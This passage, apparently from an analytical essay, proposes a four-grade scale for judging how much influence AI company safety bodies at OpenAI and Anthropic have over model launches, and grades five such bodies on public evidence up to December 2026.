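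If Kolter would have given the same reply whatever the committee had done, his refusal is no evidence either way, and the assessor's estimate in the illustrative example would stay at 50%. A truthful "never" would have lowered the estimate to 11% or 40%, and a well-documented block would have raised it to 96%.

The answer would have covered much of OpenAI's work. Kolter said the committee's concerns went beyond existential risks to include chatbots' effects on people's mental health. He also said that OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so its record from before those agreements is relevant too. Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that the commitments could be a big deal or just words on paper. "I think we don't know which one of those we're in yet," he said.

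There is a good case for confidentiality. Members may speak more bluntly if their doubts won't become public, and executives may be more willing to show them bad test results. Details of a blocked launch could reveal to attackers which safeguards are weak. Because OpenAI has few major launches, even publishing only the number of vetoes might identify the model that the committee held up. Publishing vetoes could also lead members to block something harmless to prove their independence.

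These reasons justify withholding details more than they justify withholding the whole record indefinitely. The committee could wait a year and then report how many major launches it considered, how many delays it requested and how many it obtained. Or an outsider could read the minutes and confirm those numbers. OpenAI could adapt its protocols for embedded assessors to allow such access. Some disclosure is evidently possible, since Kolter has already testified in court about requested delays.

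Confidentiality is also a bigger problem when employees are afraid to talk, because an assessor then has fewer ways to check the official account. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help assessors as well as employees, even if the committee's meetings stayed private.

### A four-grade scale

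To reach a verdict, an investor or regulator can use the scale below to grade one governance body over a stated period, such as the past two years.

| Grade | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| No evidence of influence | The body exists, but nothing connects it to a product decision |
| Consulted | A specific record or statement that the body reviewed a launch, or advised on it, before the decision |
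| Changes conditions | For at least one launch, the original plan, the body's request and the final product, which together show that safeguards or access changed because of the request |
| Changes decisions against commercial interest | For at least one launch, dated records showing that executives wanted to proceed, the body objected, and the company delayed, withheld or withdrew the product at a real cost; some of this must come from a source the company did not select |

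A substantive body should reach one of the top two grades whenever its launches carry serious risks. Doing so once is the minimum, and an assessor should be more confident if it happens repeatedly.

Anticipatory compliance also counts towards the top two grades if there is evidence of it, such as messages in which a product team drops a feature because the committee would refuse it.

Microsoft's two cases show how strict the scale is. The Smart Impression account falls just short of "changes conditions" because it omits the original plan. The facial recognition case misses the top grade because it has no dates and comes only from the company.

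The scale is harsh on secretive companies, but giving them credit for what they might be doing in private would reward them for disclosing nothing. A powerful committee whose work nobody can see would get the lowest grade. That grade describes the available evidence and doesn't show that the committee lacks influence, so an assessor should also state how likely it is that full records would change it.

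### Grades for OpenAI and Anthropic

These grades are based on public evidence up to early December 2026. High confidence in a grade would mean that the companies' full records would be unlikely to change it.

| Body | Grade | Confidence | Evidence that could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Consulted | Moderate | Its reply to the first Safeguards Report on GPT-6 Astra |
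| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Consulted | Low | The delays it requested, set beside the launch dates |
| OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI | Consulted | Moderate | Internal objections to adult mode that repeat the council's advice |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Consulted | Low | An earlier plan to launch Claude Opus 4 with lighter safeguards, and the officer's objection to it |
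| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | No evidence of influence | Low | A request from the trust, or from directors it elected, before a product changed |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the clearest case. OpenAI has stated that the group made a recommendation on Astra before the public release, so a grade of "consulted" is almost certainly not too high. It could be too low, because the group may have demanded some of Astra's new safeguards. But OpenAI could also have added those because of the Hugging Face breach.

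Given Kolter's testimony, the Safety and Security Committee probably has more influence than its grade reflects. Its grade could rise by two levels if executives granted even one request to delay a launch they had wanted to make on time. If they refused every request, the grade would stay the same and the board would need to explain the refusals.

Confidence in the wellbeing council's grade is only moderate, because the council may have influenced the employees and investors whose concerns reportedly led OpenAI to suspend adult mode.

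There is less evidence about Anthropic's bodies. The Responsible Scaling Officer had a formal role in choosing the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, but no public evidence shows that the officer did anything the chief executive would not have done alone.

No public account of Anthropic's launches and delays mentions the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust may have influenced those decisions through the directors it elects. The low grade therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic's oversight is weaker than OpenAI's.

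None of the five bodies reaches the top two grades, even though both companies have held back models at some apparent cost.

### Influence and good judgement

Even a body with the top grade may make bad decisions. Suppose that two of 20 launches are dangerous. A committee that blocks both has a block rate of 10%, and so does one that blocks two launches at random. The second committee has a 1 in 190 chance of blocking both dangerous launches, yet someone who only counted vetoes would rate the two committees as equally powerful.

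A lenient committee can approve a dangerous product, but an overly strict one can also do harm by keeping a useful tool from doctors or security staff, or by leaving customers with an older model that is less safe than the one it blocked. Mistakenly blocking a product is easier to overlook, because nobody sees how it would have performed.

The outcome of a single launch is a poor test of the committee's judgement, because reckless approvals often cause no harm and careful ones can end badly. A fairer test is whether the decision made sense given what the members knew. An assessor could give independent experts the files from several past cases, with the decisions and later events removed, and ask what they would have done. If the experts repeatedly disagree with the committee, its standards deserve a closer look, though the experts may also be wrong.

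A decision is easier to assess when the written reasons give an outsider something to check, which a note that a risk was "acceptable" does not. In the facial recognition case, Microsoft cited research showing that AI is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, so an outsider can check whether the evidence supported refusing the technology's use in traffic stops and whether it also applied to the prisons.

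Forecasts are even better. If a committee estimated a 5% chance of serious misuse for each of 20 products it approved, it should expect about one case. If six occurred, the committee badly underestimated the risk, regardless of how much it influenced the launches.
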